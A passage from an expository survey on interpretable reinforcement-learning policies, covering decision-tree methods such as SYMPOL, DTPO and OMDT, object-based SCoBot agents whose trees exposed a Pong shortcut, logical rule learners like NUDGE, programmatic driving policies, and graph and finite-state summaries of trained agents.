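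During training, a neural network still estimates how good each state is, but the finished policy does not need it. To make training more stable, SYMPOL collects more and more experience before each update, up to 128 times the initial amount. The table compares its returns with those of other trees. The last row gives the average number of nodes, counting tests and leaves.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, up to 5 levels | Distilled tree, up to 8 levels | Converted soft tree |
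|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 |
| MountainCar, adjustable force | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 |
| Nodes | | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | 16.5 |

The distilled trees come from a simplified version of VIPER. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which presents SYMPOL again, reports that the full VIPER algorithm does about equally well for small trees, so the comparison is fair. SYMPOL's clearest success is on the pendulum, where the distilled trees failed as badly as the small trees that Engelhardt and colleagues had fitted to a network. In MountainCar, training the tree directly has no advantage, and SYMPOL's tree mainly encodes the familiar rule of pushing in the direction of motion. In LunarLander, SYMPOL's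 tree scores higher than the other trees but almost 300 points lower than the network.

SYMPOL did better in grid worlds whose features are categories, such as whether a square contains lava. In one of them it scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network. A readable tree proved useful in another grid world, DistShift. The goal was always in the top right corner during training, and SYMPOL's agent reached it reliably. But its tree showed that the agent had only learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. Marton and colleagues concluded that it had not learned the actual task. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with neural networks. When they retrained it with random positions, the agent learned a new tree that recognised the goal and solved the varied levels.

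Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use policy gradients without differentiating a tree at all. Their algorithm, DTPO, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps. Its leaves hold a probability for each action.
2. For every step, estimate whether the action did better or worse than expected, and shift its probability accordingly.
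3. Fit a completely new tree to the shifted probabilities with an ordinary tree-growing program.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective, and otherwise go back to the old one.

At the end of training, each leaf keeps only its most probable action. Because DTPO rebuilds the whole tree every time, it can correct a bad test at the top. This takes a lot of experience, about 15 million steps in total, because each batch has to contain everything the previous tree had learned.

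With trees of at most 16 leaves, DTPO and VIPER performed similarly on average over 17 tasks, but they failed on different ones. VIPER depends on a good teacher trained by Q-learning. In a three-dimensional navigation task, the teacher and VIPER both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3.

### Growing a tree one split at a time

An older approach starts with a single leaf and adds tests during Q-learning. Earlier methods of this kind split a leaf whenever that would represent the Q-values more accurately. This makes trees larger than necessary, because two states can have very different values and still call for the same action. Conservative Q-Improvement (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) adds a test only if it is likely to raise the return.

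Each leaf stores Q-values for the actions, and also keeps a list of possible splits with separate Q-values for the two sides. Suppose the agent reaches a leaf in 40% of its steps, and the action it takes there is worth 5. Under one possible split, the best action would be worth 8 on the left and 6 on the right, and the agent visits both sides equally often. The expected gain is

0.4 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8

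The program makes the best available split once that split's gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts high, falls slightly with every step and returns to its starting value after each split. If it starts at 10 and shrinks by 0.01% per step, the program waits about 25,000 steps before accepting a gain of 0.8. In the meantime, a better split may appear and the estimates become more reliable.

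Roth and colleagues tested Conservative Q-Improvement on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An earlier tree-growing method produced a tree of 194 nodes with an average reward of −75.7 per episode. Conservative Q-Improvement grew a tree of 20 nodes and averaged −18.6. With settings chosen for small size, it produced 7 nodes, and in nine of ten runs its reward was almost as good, at −18.8 on average. The tenth run failed to learn a good policy. The improvement is large, but it comes from a single task. The method also never revises a split, so an early mistake stays in the tree. Roth and colleagues suggest rebalancing as a next step.

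### Turning each question into an action

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, change the task and leave the learning algorithm almost unchanged. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a reinforcement-learning task: its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) In the new task, the agent observes only a lower and an upper bound for each feature, and it can use an action to ask a question that narrows the bounds.

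In MountainCar, the agent would start each step knowing only that the velocity is between −0.07 and 0.07 and the position between −1.2 and 0.6. It might test whether the velocity is above 0, the middle of its range. If it is, the velocity bounds become 0 and 0.07, and the agent can run another test or push the car. A test does not move the car, but it carries a small penalty. After a push, the bounds return to their full range.

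A network that sees only the bounds has to treat all states with the same bounds alike, as a tree does. A program extracts the tree by giving the network the full bounds and recording the network's question as the root. It then follows both answers and continues until every branch ends in a push. The tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, and the penalty encourages short paths.

In a production task where some items require other items as parts, the trees had an average depth of 3.9, compared with 6.0 for VIPER, and earned almost the same reward. A second task was designed to show how a limit on depth affects imitation. The agent travels 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit, while the other two have potholes that each subtract 5 points. A tree deep enough to store where the potholes are can earn nearly 50 points, while a shallow tree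 does best by staying in the first lane and earning 45. When the tree was too shallow to dodge the potholes, Topin and colleagues' agents switched to the first lane, whereas VIPER kept imitating a teacher that dodged, and drove into potholes.

The rewritten task is hard to learn. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, tested deep-learning agents on seven tiny problems, each with 16 data points that a tree with two levels of tests can classify perfectly. None of the agents found the best tree consistently. An agent has to choose well without randomising, seeing the actual state or remembering anything beyond the bounds, and learning such policies is an open problem. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the networks with exact calculations, they traced most of the failure to the networks' approximation errors. They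 found an efficient solution for classification, but it does not apply to tasks in which actions change the next state.

### Searching for the best possible tree

None of these methods can show whether a better tree of the same size exists. OMDT, a 2023 method by Vos and Verwer, can do so if the task has a limited number of states and all its transition probabilities are known. It builds on a standard way to solve such tasks with linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

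The unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a), which count how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. If R(s, a) is the expected reward, the return is

Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. The frequencies have to be consistent with the task. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a)

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a) is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a, and the sum on the right covers all s′ and a. In words, the agent acts in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Adding up these equations for all states shows that the frequencies sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

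So far, the program can choose a separate action for every state. Further variables, each either 0 or 1, force the choices into a tree:

- Every node selects exactly one feature and one threshold.
- For each state s and node m, d(s, m) is 0 if the state goes left there and 1 if it goes right.
- Every leaf t selects exactly one action, so c(t, a) is 1 for that action and 0 for the others.
- The policy takes exactly one action per state, so π(s, a) is 1 for that action and 0 for the others.

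Two more constraints connect these parts. Take a leaf that a state reaches by going left at node 1 and right at node 2. The program requires

(1 − d(s, 1)) + d(s, 2) + c(t, a) − 2 ≤ π(s, a)

If the state reaches the leaf and the leaf selects action a, the left side is 1, and the policy has to take that action. In all other cases the left side is 0 or less, and the constraint has no effect. The last constraint, x(s, a) ≤ 100 × π(s, a), sets the frequency of every other action to zero. The program therefore maximises the return over trees alone. A standard solver tracks the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the return of any tree. When the best tree's return equals that limit, the tree is provably the best of its size.

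Vos and Verwer limited trees to three levels of tests, so at most eight leaves, and ran each method for up to two hours. In 8 of 13 small tasks, the best tree came close to the best policy of any size. In 7 tasks, the solver also proved that no better tree existed. The table shows selected results, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT | Proved optimal? |
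|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

On the frozen lake, the agent has to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. It moves in the chosen direction or to either side of it, each with equal probability. VIPER's teacher often crossed the right-hand part of the largest lake, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to control the agent there. But the student never got that far, and it didn't have enough leaves to avoid the holes on the left. VIPER collects data in the states its student visits, but it also keeps all earlier data, including the teacher's, which is probably why it used leaves on a region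 the student never reached. OMDT used its leaves on squares that its agent visits.

Tic-tac-toe shows the limits of exact search. The optimization problem has about 61,000 variables and 218,000 constraints, and after two hours the solver was still far from a good tree. VIPER found a better tree than the solver's in 21 seconds.

How well a method explores, or how good its teacher is, can matter more than whether it imitates, so these two results do not show that one approach is better for mazes and the other for board games. In Vos and Verwer's later comparison, with 16 leaves and a teacher that had to learn by trial and error, VIPER scored 0.62 on the largest lake and DTPO scored 0.15. In tic-tac-toe, DTPO scored 0.86 and VIPER 0.67. The reward on the lake comes only at the far end, and a network trained by policy gradients scored just 0.01 there.

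More recent programs extend exact search to larger tasks. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) alternates between calculating the value of every state under the current tree and, with these values fixed, searching for the tree whose next actions lead to the best results. Because the values are fixed, a choice in one state no longer affects the others, which makes the search much easier. Given an hour and a starting tree from OMDT, SPOT raised the score on one task with 4,093 states from 0.05 to 0.64. On the tiger task the score fell from 0.81 to 0.65, although SPOT without the starting tree reached 0.84. All versions scored about −1.0 in tic-tac-toe, so the figures are evidently not comparable with Vos and Verwer's. SPOT guarantees the best result only if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy.

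Andriushchenko and colleagues' program can discard whole groups of trees at once. For each group, it finds the best policy whose action in each state is one that some tree in the group would choose there. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the group. Otherwise, it checks whether a single tree can represent the policy, and splits the group if not. The program can also shrink an existing tree. For a task with 1.5 million states, it cut one from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the optimal performance.

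### When a small tree costs return

A small tree can match the optimal return if at least one optimal policy divides the states into a few rectangular regions, even if a solver or a network finds a different policy. Andriushchenko and colleagues report cases in which some optimal policy fits into two levels of tests, while the one their solver computed does not fit into five. In the three-dimensional navigation task, an exact copy of the solver's policy took 68 tests, and OMDT's tree earned the same return with 7. Trees can be this much smaller because many actions are equally good, as in the four-by-four grid, which has 512 optimal policies.

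A loss is unavoidable if every optimal policy needs more regions than the tree has leaves. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a slippery maze with a single optimal policy, which reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average. The smallest tree that represents this policy has four levels of tests. The best tree with two levels takes 13.3 steps, only 4% more, because it has too few tests to describe a staircase-shaped corner and steers around it. The losses proved for the two smaller frozen lakes are similar, since no tree with eight leaves can score above 0.96 on one or 0.95 on the other. A tree also cannot use more actions than it has leaves, so a tic-tac-toe player with eight leaves has at least one of the nine squares it can never choose.

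The number of leaves needed varies widely between tasks. In Vos and Verwer's experiments, near-optimal play required 4 leaves in CartPole, 8 on the smallest lake and 16 for a pendulum with two possible torques. A version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down required between 64 and 128. Vos and Verwer could explain parts of a 29-node tree for this task, such as two mirror-image branches that bring the cart back to the centre, but thought the whole tree might be too large to interpret.

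A low score does not show that small trees are inadequate unless there is a proof that no small tree can do better. OMDT's 0.43 in tic-tac-toe was not the best possible score for a tree of its depth, because VIPER's tree of the same depth scored 0.80. SYMPOL's −57 in LunarLander is probably not the best a small tree can do either. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree scored 206 with only 32 leaves, although that was in the version of the game with adjustable engines. In both cases a good small tree seems to exist, but the training method did not find it.

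Even a proven loss in performance applies only to the features and types of test a tree is allowed to use. A single oblique split, which tests a combination of features, might describe the maze's staircase. In Garrido-Merchán's key-and-door puzzle, small trees matched the teacher once their features gave positions relative to the agent.

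## Can rules be stated in concepts people already use?

Several research groups have changed the features the tree is built from instead of improving the tree itself. They give the agent named objects, relations or commands, and it learns rules or programs in those terms.

### From pixels to objects

*OCAtari* (2023) describes software that turns each frame of an Atari video game from pixels into a list of objects, each with a category, such as "ball", and a position. One version finds the objects in the image by their colours and usual positions. The other reads them from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which needs less computation.

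Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used such lists to build agents called SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that lets information through only as concepts people can name. SCoBots have two bottlenecks in a row, followed by the choice of action:

1. Objects: The agent receives a list of objects with properties such as position, previous position, size and colour.
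2. Relations: Formulas that people chose in advance compute quantities such as an object's velocity or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. Action: A small neural network learns from reward to choose actions based on these quantities, and VIPER then distils it into a decision tree.

In the game Skiing, for example, one path through the tree ends in "right" because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag of a gate is more than 15 pixels.

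The relations help trees more than networks. In Pong, a paddle should move up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it. The boundary between these two cases is slanted when plotted against the two heights, but a tree needs only one test if the difference between the heights is a feature. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games but the networks did worse in only one, since a network can compute a difference by itself.

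With the relations, the trees scored about as well as networks that learned from pixels. But both kinds of agent trained on 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual amount for these games, so this is weak evidence about fully trained networks.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The first SCoBot for this game won by an average of 17.2 points out of a possible 21. But when the researchers examined its decision tree, they found a test on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was moving its paddle to the height of its opponent's and largely ignoring the ball.

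This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. The researchers recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that lines up with its opponent therefore also lines up with the ball, and the reward does not favor either strategy. Delfosse and colleagues suspect that the paddle was the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

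One path through a tree shows only what the agent tests in one situation, so the researchers checked their interpretation by changing the game. In a version called NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, it stands still after returning the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains that while the ball is travelling towards the agent, a program keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position in the console's memory with its previous value. The opponent's paddle then no longer shows where the ball is.

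In NoEnemy, the scores of the SCoBot and of networks trained on pixels fell to the level of random play, which suggests that the networks had learned the same shortcut as the SCoBot. Importance maps, a common way of explaining such networks, highlight the parts of the image that influence an action. They had not revealed the shortcut. They had marked the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the network was following the ball.

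NoEnemy alone is not conclusive, since an agent might fail only because it has never seen a screen without an opponent. LazyEnemy is a better test because everything stays visible and only the link between paddle and ball is broken. Blüml and colleagues report that performance dropped there too. The altered game can be learned, as agents in *HackAtari* (2024) did when they trained on it from the start.

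To correct the problem, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with features they considered irrelevant, such as colours, and trained a new agent. It won the normal game by an average of 17.5 points, almost the same as before, so the shortcut had not improved the score. The new agent could play against an invisible opponent too. Adding a reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

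In Kangaroo, the vocabulary was adequate, but the reward encouraged the wrong behavior. The player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The tree showed that the agent was punching monkeys for points. After the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the baby, the agent completed the level.

Blüml and colleagues later tested many agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. SCoBots lost the least, about 20% of their score overall. Colour changes hardly affected them, but they lost 30% or more in 6 of the 15 games examined more closely. About 130 people also played these 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes and took a test on the original before switching to the altered version, and their scores rose in 13 games. Using named objects therefore doesn't prevent an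 agent from learning shortcuts, although it can make them easier to find and remove. An agent can also cope with altered games without using named objects. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with a larger network, still scored above expert human level on average, even though it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

### Rules with variables

A SCoBot's tree refers to particular objects, such as the player's paddle. Rules in first-order logic can also contain variables, which stand for any object that meets the conditions. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the blocks world, a classic puzzle in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks. Their agent learned two rules:

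- Move X onto Y if X is at the top of a stack, X is on Z, and Y is the floor.
- Move X onto Y if X and Y are both at the top of a stack and the goal is to have X on Y.

Conditions such as "is on" are called predicates, and they are true or false for particular objects. Different variables must stand for different objects. Suppose block c is on b, b is on a, and the goal is to have a on b. The first rule moves c and then b to the floor. It does not apply to a block already on the floor, because Y and Z would then both be the floor. Now a and b are both free, so the second rule puts a on b.

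The same two rules work for other goals and for more blocks. Without variables, each rule would need a separate copy for every ordered pair of blocks, which makes 180 rules for ten blocks.

Earlier relational reinforcement learning searched for such rules with purely symbolic methods. Hazra and De Raedt instead train a neural network to propose them. For every condition that could appear in a rule, the network gives a probability that it belongs there, and this probability also serves as the condition's weight. In each state, a rule with n conditions gets the score

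max(0, sum of the weights of the conditions that hold − (n − 1))

A rule might have two conditions, weighted 0.8 and 0.7. If both hold, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. If only the first holds, the sum is negative and the score is 0. The formula is a gradual version of "and", so training can improve the weights in small steps. In the researchers' example, a second action has a score of 0, and the two scores become probabilities of 62% and 38%. A policy-gradient method then adjusts the weights. A reader needs only the finished rules, not the network that proposed them.

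This method can also discourage redundant conditions. If a rule requires that X is less than Y, Y is less than Z, and X is less than Z, the last condition follows from the other two. Users can specify such relationships in advance, and training then penalises rules that include the implied conditions.

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use a trained network as a teacher in the search for rules. Their system, NUDGE, plays games such as GetOut, in which the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. A rule for this game looks like this:

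right(agent) ← type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), ¬has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)

The arrow means "if", the commas mean "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, the agent should go right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right. NUDGE finds its rules in four steps:

1. It starts with a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an enemy".
2. It creates more specific versions by adding one condition at a time.
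3. It compares each version's action probabilities with the teacher's in recorded states, and keeps the best few for further refinement. A correction prevents general rules from winning merely because they apply more often.
4. It gives the selected rules random weights and trains these on reward.

The last step uses the difference

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is a neural network's estimate of the return from a state and the other symbols are the same as in Q-learning. If δ is positive, NUDGE adjusts the weights to make the chosen action more likely in such states. In Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, the smallest version of NUDGE had 8 rules. A version without the teacher's guidance had 40 and did worse.

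Someone who reads only the words of the rules misses an essential part of the policy, the weights. In Loot, the rules earned 5.66 with their learned weights. When the researchers set all the weights to 1, the same rules earned 0.51, about as much as random play at 0.57.

Familiar predicates make a policy easy to edit. In another game, the agent is a fish that has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. In a variant, the colour of the other fish determines which ones are safe. The researchers replaced "is bigger" with "has the same colour" in the rules, and NUDGE scored 3.26 without retraining. A neural network trained on the original game scored −0.37 and could not have been adapted by replacing a predicate.

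### Programs as policies

Programs can combine rules with arithmetic and memory. They are a less common form of policy than decision trees, and Saulières counts 8 works that use them. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that finds programs for driving a simulated racing car. There are too many possible programs to search them all, so a person first supplies a sketch, a grammar that restricts what the program may contain. The paper's sketch allows PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas for keeping a quantity close to a target, and conditions for switching between them.

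One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. It uses only two of the car's 29 sensors and amounts to this:

- The target for engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise.
- Acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five differences from the target) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed).

This is easy to calculate but takes some work to understand. Through the last term, a rise of 0.01 in engine speed in one step lowers the acceleration by about as much as being 0.12 below the target raises it. The car therefore eases off whenever the engine is speeding up quickly, even if engine speed is still well below the target. The condition about the centre line probably matters little, because the position ranges from −1 to 1 and the car is rarely within 0.001 of the middle. On the easier of two tracks,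 a program without any conditions was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap.

The search starts from a program that imitates a trained network. Each round, the algorithm examines programs with a similar structure, tunes their numbers and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. It then drives a lap with this program and adds new data as DAgger does. It stops when the return no longer improves. Without the sketch or the new data, the algorithm found no program that could finish a race within twelve hours. Without the network's guidance, it found one only for the easier track, and that program took more than twice as long per lap.

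Even the best programs were slower than the network, by 13% on the easier track and 45% on the harder one. But they could drive on four new tracks where the network always crashed. Verma and colleagues saw this as an advantage of programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded only because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for forward speed. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds, and the share of the new networks that finished each unfamiliar track.

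| Track | Original network | Program | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | crashed | 1:41 | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | crashed | 1:52 | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | crashed | 3:17 | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | crashed | 3:20 | 2:46 (100%) |

Caution evidently explains much of the difference, but training a cautious network did not reliably produce a good driver. Only 13 of the 30 networks trained on CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg learned to complete their track, and the last column excludes the rest.

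Rajabpour and colleagues found a second explanation in Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. Its programs consist of commands such as "move" and tests such as "is the way ahead clear?". Programs developed on small grids worked perfectly on 100-by-100 grids in two of five tasks, while networks that saw the whole grid scored practically zero on the large grids in all five. A simpler network, given the same limited kind of information as the programs plus its own last action, scored perfectly on the large grids in four tasks. The limited vocabulary therefore helped agents handle larger grids whether or not the policy was a program.

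Programs still have an advantage for readers when they can store the current stage of a task. Rajabpour and colleagues give an example, adapted from a 2020 paper by Inala and colleagues, of a car leaving a space between two parked cars. The policy has separate modes. In one, the car drives forwards to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front. In the next, it reverses to the right. Once it has cleared the car in front, it switches to a mode for straightening up. Each mode corresponds to a recognisable part of the manoeuvre, so a reader can see what an action is for. A rule list without memory would have to use the car's position alone to choose between driving forwards and reversing.

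None of this shows that people understand the programs. Verma and colleagues say their programs are human-readable by construction and that interpretability is hard to demonstrate with experiments.

### Who supplies the concepts?

All these methods depend on people to choose the objects, predicates or commands, so part of what a reader understands comes from the designers. In NUDGE, the rules for going right were originally named "right 1" and "right 2". Delfosse and colleagues renamed one of them "right to key" for clarity. The rule's conditions support this name, but the purpose it expresses is the researchers' interpretation.

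In *Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi study agents that collect fruit on a grid. The programming language for the agents' policies includes functions, added by the researchers, that give the direction of the fruit. They write that the programs are not interpretable without such strong assumptions in the language. Even with these functions, the complete policy combines 25 formulas, and the researchers printed only the part of one formula that explains picking up a fruit, because the whole formula was too long.

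A more serious problem is that rules cannot express anything the vocabulary leaves out. In Boxing, another Atari game, SCoBots scored 97.1 with the full set of features, but only 69.0 after Delfosse and colleagues removed those they considered unimportant. The agent had lost the boxers' previous positions and velocities, so it probably could not tell which way its opponent was moving. The same kind of intervention had fixed the agent in Pong. Other concepts were missing from the start. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, distances between objects do not describe the maze walls, and the researchers acknowledge that they would need to add concepts that do.

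Software can learn to recognise the objects itself. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built a SCoBot that finds objects in the image without labelled examples, groups them by appearance and follows them from frame to frame. It then turns its neural policy into if-then rules that vote on the action. The table compares this agent with one that receives the correct objects from the game's memory. Both use the setup in which the rules scored best with detected objects.

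| Game | Network, correct objects | Rules, correct objects | Network, detected objects | Rules, detected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Boxing | 93.0 | 91.2 | 65.0 | 51.8 |

Detection works well enough for Pong but not for Boxing, where errors from each stage add up. In Skiing, the software mistook many trees for the skier. The Pong result is fragile, since the rules scored −7.6 with detected objects when the researchers kept all the features. Even when detection succeeds, people have to choose the formulas for the relations.

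Programs can invent predicates too, but invented predicates come without a meaning. CIGOL's user solved this problem by typing "adjacent", and Delfosse and colleagues cite it as a reason NUDGE does not invent any. A language model can suggest predicates that already have familiar names. Blüml and colleagues describe a 2025 system, BlendRL, that uses language models this way. This saves people from having to write a vocabulary, but a familiar name can mislead. A predicate called "close to the enemy" is informative only if its formula matches what a reader would call close, and someone has to check that.

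BlendRL also addresses missing concepts by combining logic rules with a neural policy. The network can respond to things that no predicate describes, so an incomplete vocabulary doesn't have to limit the agent's performance. But the network's share of the decisions is as hard to read as before. How much the rules help a reader depends on how often they determine the action and whether the reader can tell when they do.

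The Pong agent is the best evidence that a vocabulary chosen by people can still reveal something they did not expect. The researchers included the distance between the paddles among many features, but they did not know that the agent would rely on it. If they had left out the opponent's paddle from the start as irrelevant, the SCoBot would have played just as well, but nothing in its tree would have led them to suspect that the networks trained on pixels were following the opponent.

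## Can a policy be summarised instead of read in full?

A policy written in familiar terms can still be too long to read, like the 25 formulas for collecting fruit. A summary deliberately leaves out part of the policy, so the reader has to trust that nothing important is missing. Some summaries are diagrams of which situations usually follow each other, while others answer a single question or explain a single action in words. Many also indicate what an action leads to, which plain rules do not.

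### Grouping states into a graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as an abstract policy graph. Each node stands for a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow shows how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. Saulières counts 34 readable imitations of opaque agents, 9 of which are graphs.

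A small production task shows how the groups arise. The agent has to make item 1, which uses up one item 3 and one item 4. Making item 3 also uses up an item 4, and item 4 needs no parts. The agent can make an item 2 as well, but nothing requires it. It can hold at most one of each item, and every step except the last costs one point. The program builds the graph as follows:

1. Put all recorded states in which the agent takes the same action into one group.
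2. In each group, calculate the importance of every yes-or-no feature as (V₁ − V₀) × √(p₁ × p₀). V₁ and V₀ are the average expected returns of the states where the feature is true and false, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of these states in the group.
3. Find the feature with the largest importance, ignoring the sign, and split its group in two by that feature. Repeat until every importance is below a threshold.
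4. Draw the arrows. If 30% of the recorded steps from one group lead to another, the arrow between them gets a probability of 30%.

The group for "make item 4" starts with four states. The two without an item 3 have an expected return of −3 and the two with one have −1, so the importance of item 3 is 2 × √0.25 = 1. The importance of item 2 is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the group splits once, and the eight unfinished states of the task become a chain of four nodes:

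make item 4 → make item 3 → make item 4 → make item 1

A rule list needs only one rule for item 4, "make it if there is none", but the graph has two nodes for item 4 because the item serves a different purpose each time.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on randomly generated tasks of this kind. With 15 items, or 32,768 states, the graphs correctly classified more than 93% of features as relevant or irrelevant in a given state, even when the program had seen only a tenth of the states. The graphs also stayed small when the number of states rose to over a billion. In tasks without chance, they predicted later actions perfectly. When items sometimes survived being used as parts, predictions became steadily less accurate further ahead. Each arrow averages over all the states in a group, and the states an agent reaches by a particular route may not be typical of the group.

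Rare states are easy to lose in such a graph. Suppose a feature is true in only 1% of a group's states but lowers the expected return by 4 points. The square root is then about 0.1 and the importance about 0.4, which is too low to split the group. The graph still shows the right action for the rare states, because a group never mixes actions, but it shows them as having the group's usual future when their expected return is lower. Topin and Veloso announced a user study, but their paper reports only computed measures.

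### Agents with memory

An agent with memory may act differently in two situations that look the same, so a summary of its policy has to include what it remembers. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such agents into finite-state machines. A machine of this kind has a fixed set of memory states, each with one action, and a table of which observation leads from which state to which. The conversion has four steps:

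1. Train a small network to compress the agent's memory into a code and restore it again. Each digit of the code is −1, 0 or 1. Train another network to do the same for observations.
2. Insert both networks into the agent, so that only information that fits into the codes can affect its actions. If its play gets worse, train it further to match the original action probabilities.
3. Let the agent play, and record every code that occurs and every transition between codes.
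4. Merge equivalent states, meaning states from which the same observations always lead to the same actions.

A memory code with 64 three-valued digits allows about 3 × 10³⁰ states, but fewer than 400 occurred in Pong, and merging reduced them to three or four. In three artificial tasks where the smallest correct machine was known, the method found it in 11 of 12 attempts.

The machines showed things about Atari agents that are hard to see by watching them play. The smallest machine for Pong had three states and ten observations and achieved a perfect score. Each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the machine did not need memory and amounted to ten rules. The Bowling machine had only one observation, so its actions did not depend on the screen. It went through a fixed sequence of moves and then repeated a loop.

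In Breakout, however, the score fell from 773 to 423 at best, because the machine lacked one response. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The codes did not capture this rare situation, so the machine waited until time ran out.

### Reading the machine correctly

A finite-state machine can play perfectly and still mislead the person reading it. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found the small merged machines very difficult to interpret. Merging states preserves the actions but ignores what the states mean, and Pong frames that look quite different to a person ended up in the same state.

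The researchers therefore kept the large machine and simplified only its diagram. For example, they replaced each run of states that had only one possible next step with a single arrow, and merged parallel arrows. This left the decision points, the states in which the next step depends on the observation. One Pong machine with almost 400 states had a single decision point in the simplified diagram. The agent reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops.

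When the researchers highlighted the parts of the image that influenced this choice, the ball and the tips of the paddles stood out. The images behind the different choices were almost identical, so the highlighting made the choice look more strategic than it was. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate loop for each. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an even number.

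They removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, to find out which choices mattered. They left each branch out if the score held up without it. In Pong, one loop was enough for a perfect score. The table shows results for other tasks.

| Task | Decision points | After pruning | Return | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
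| CartPole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −79.9 |
| LunarLander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

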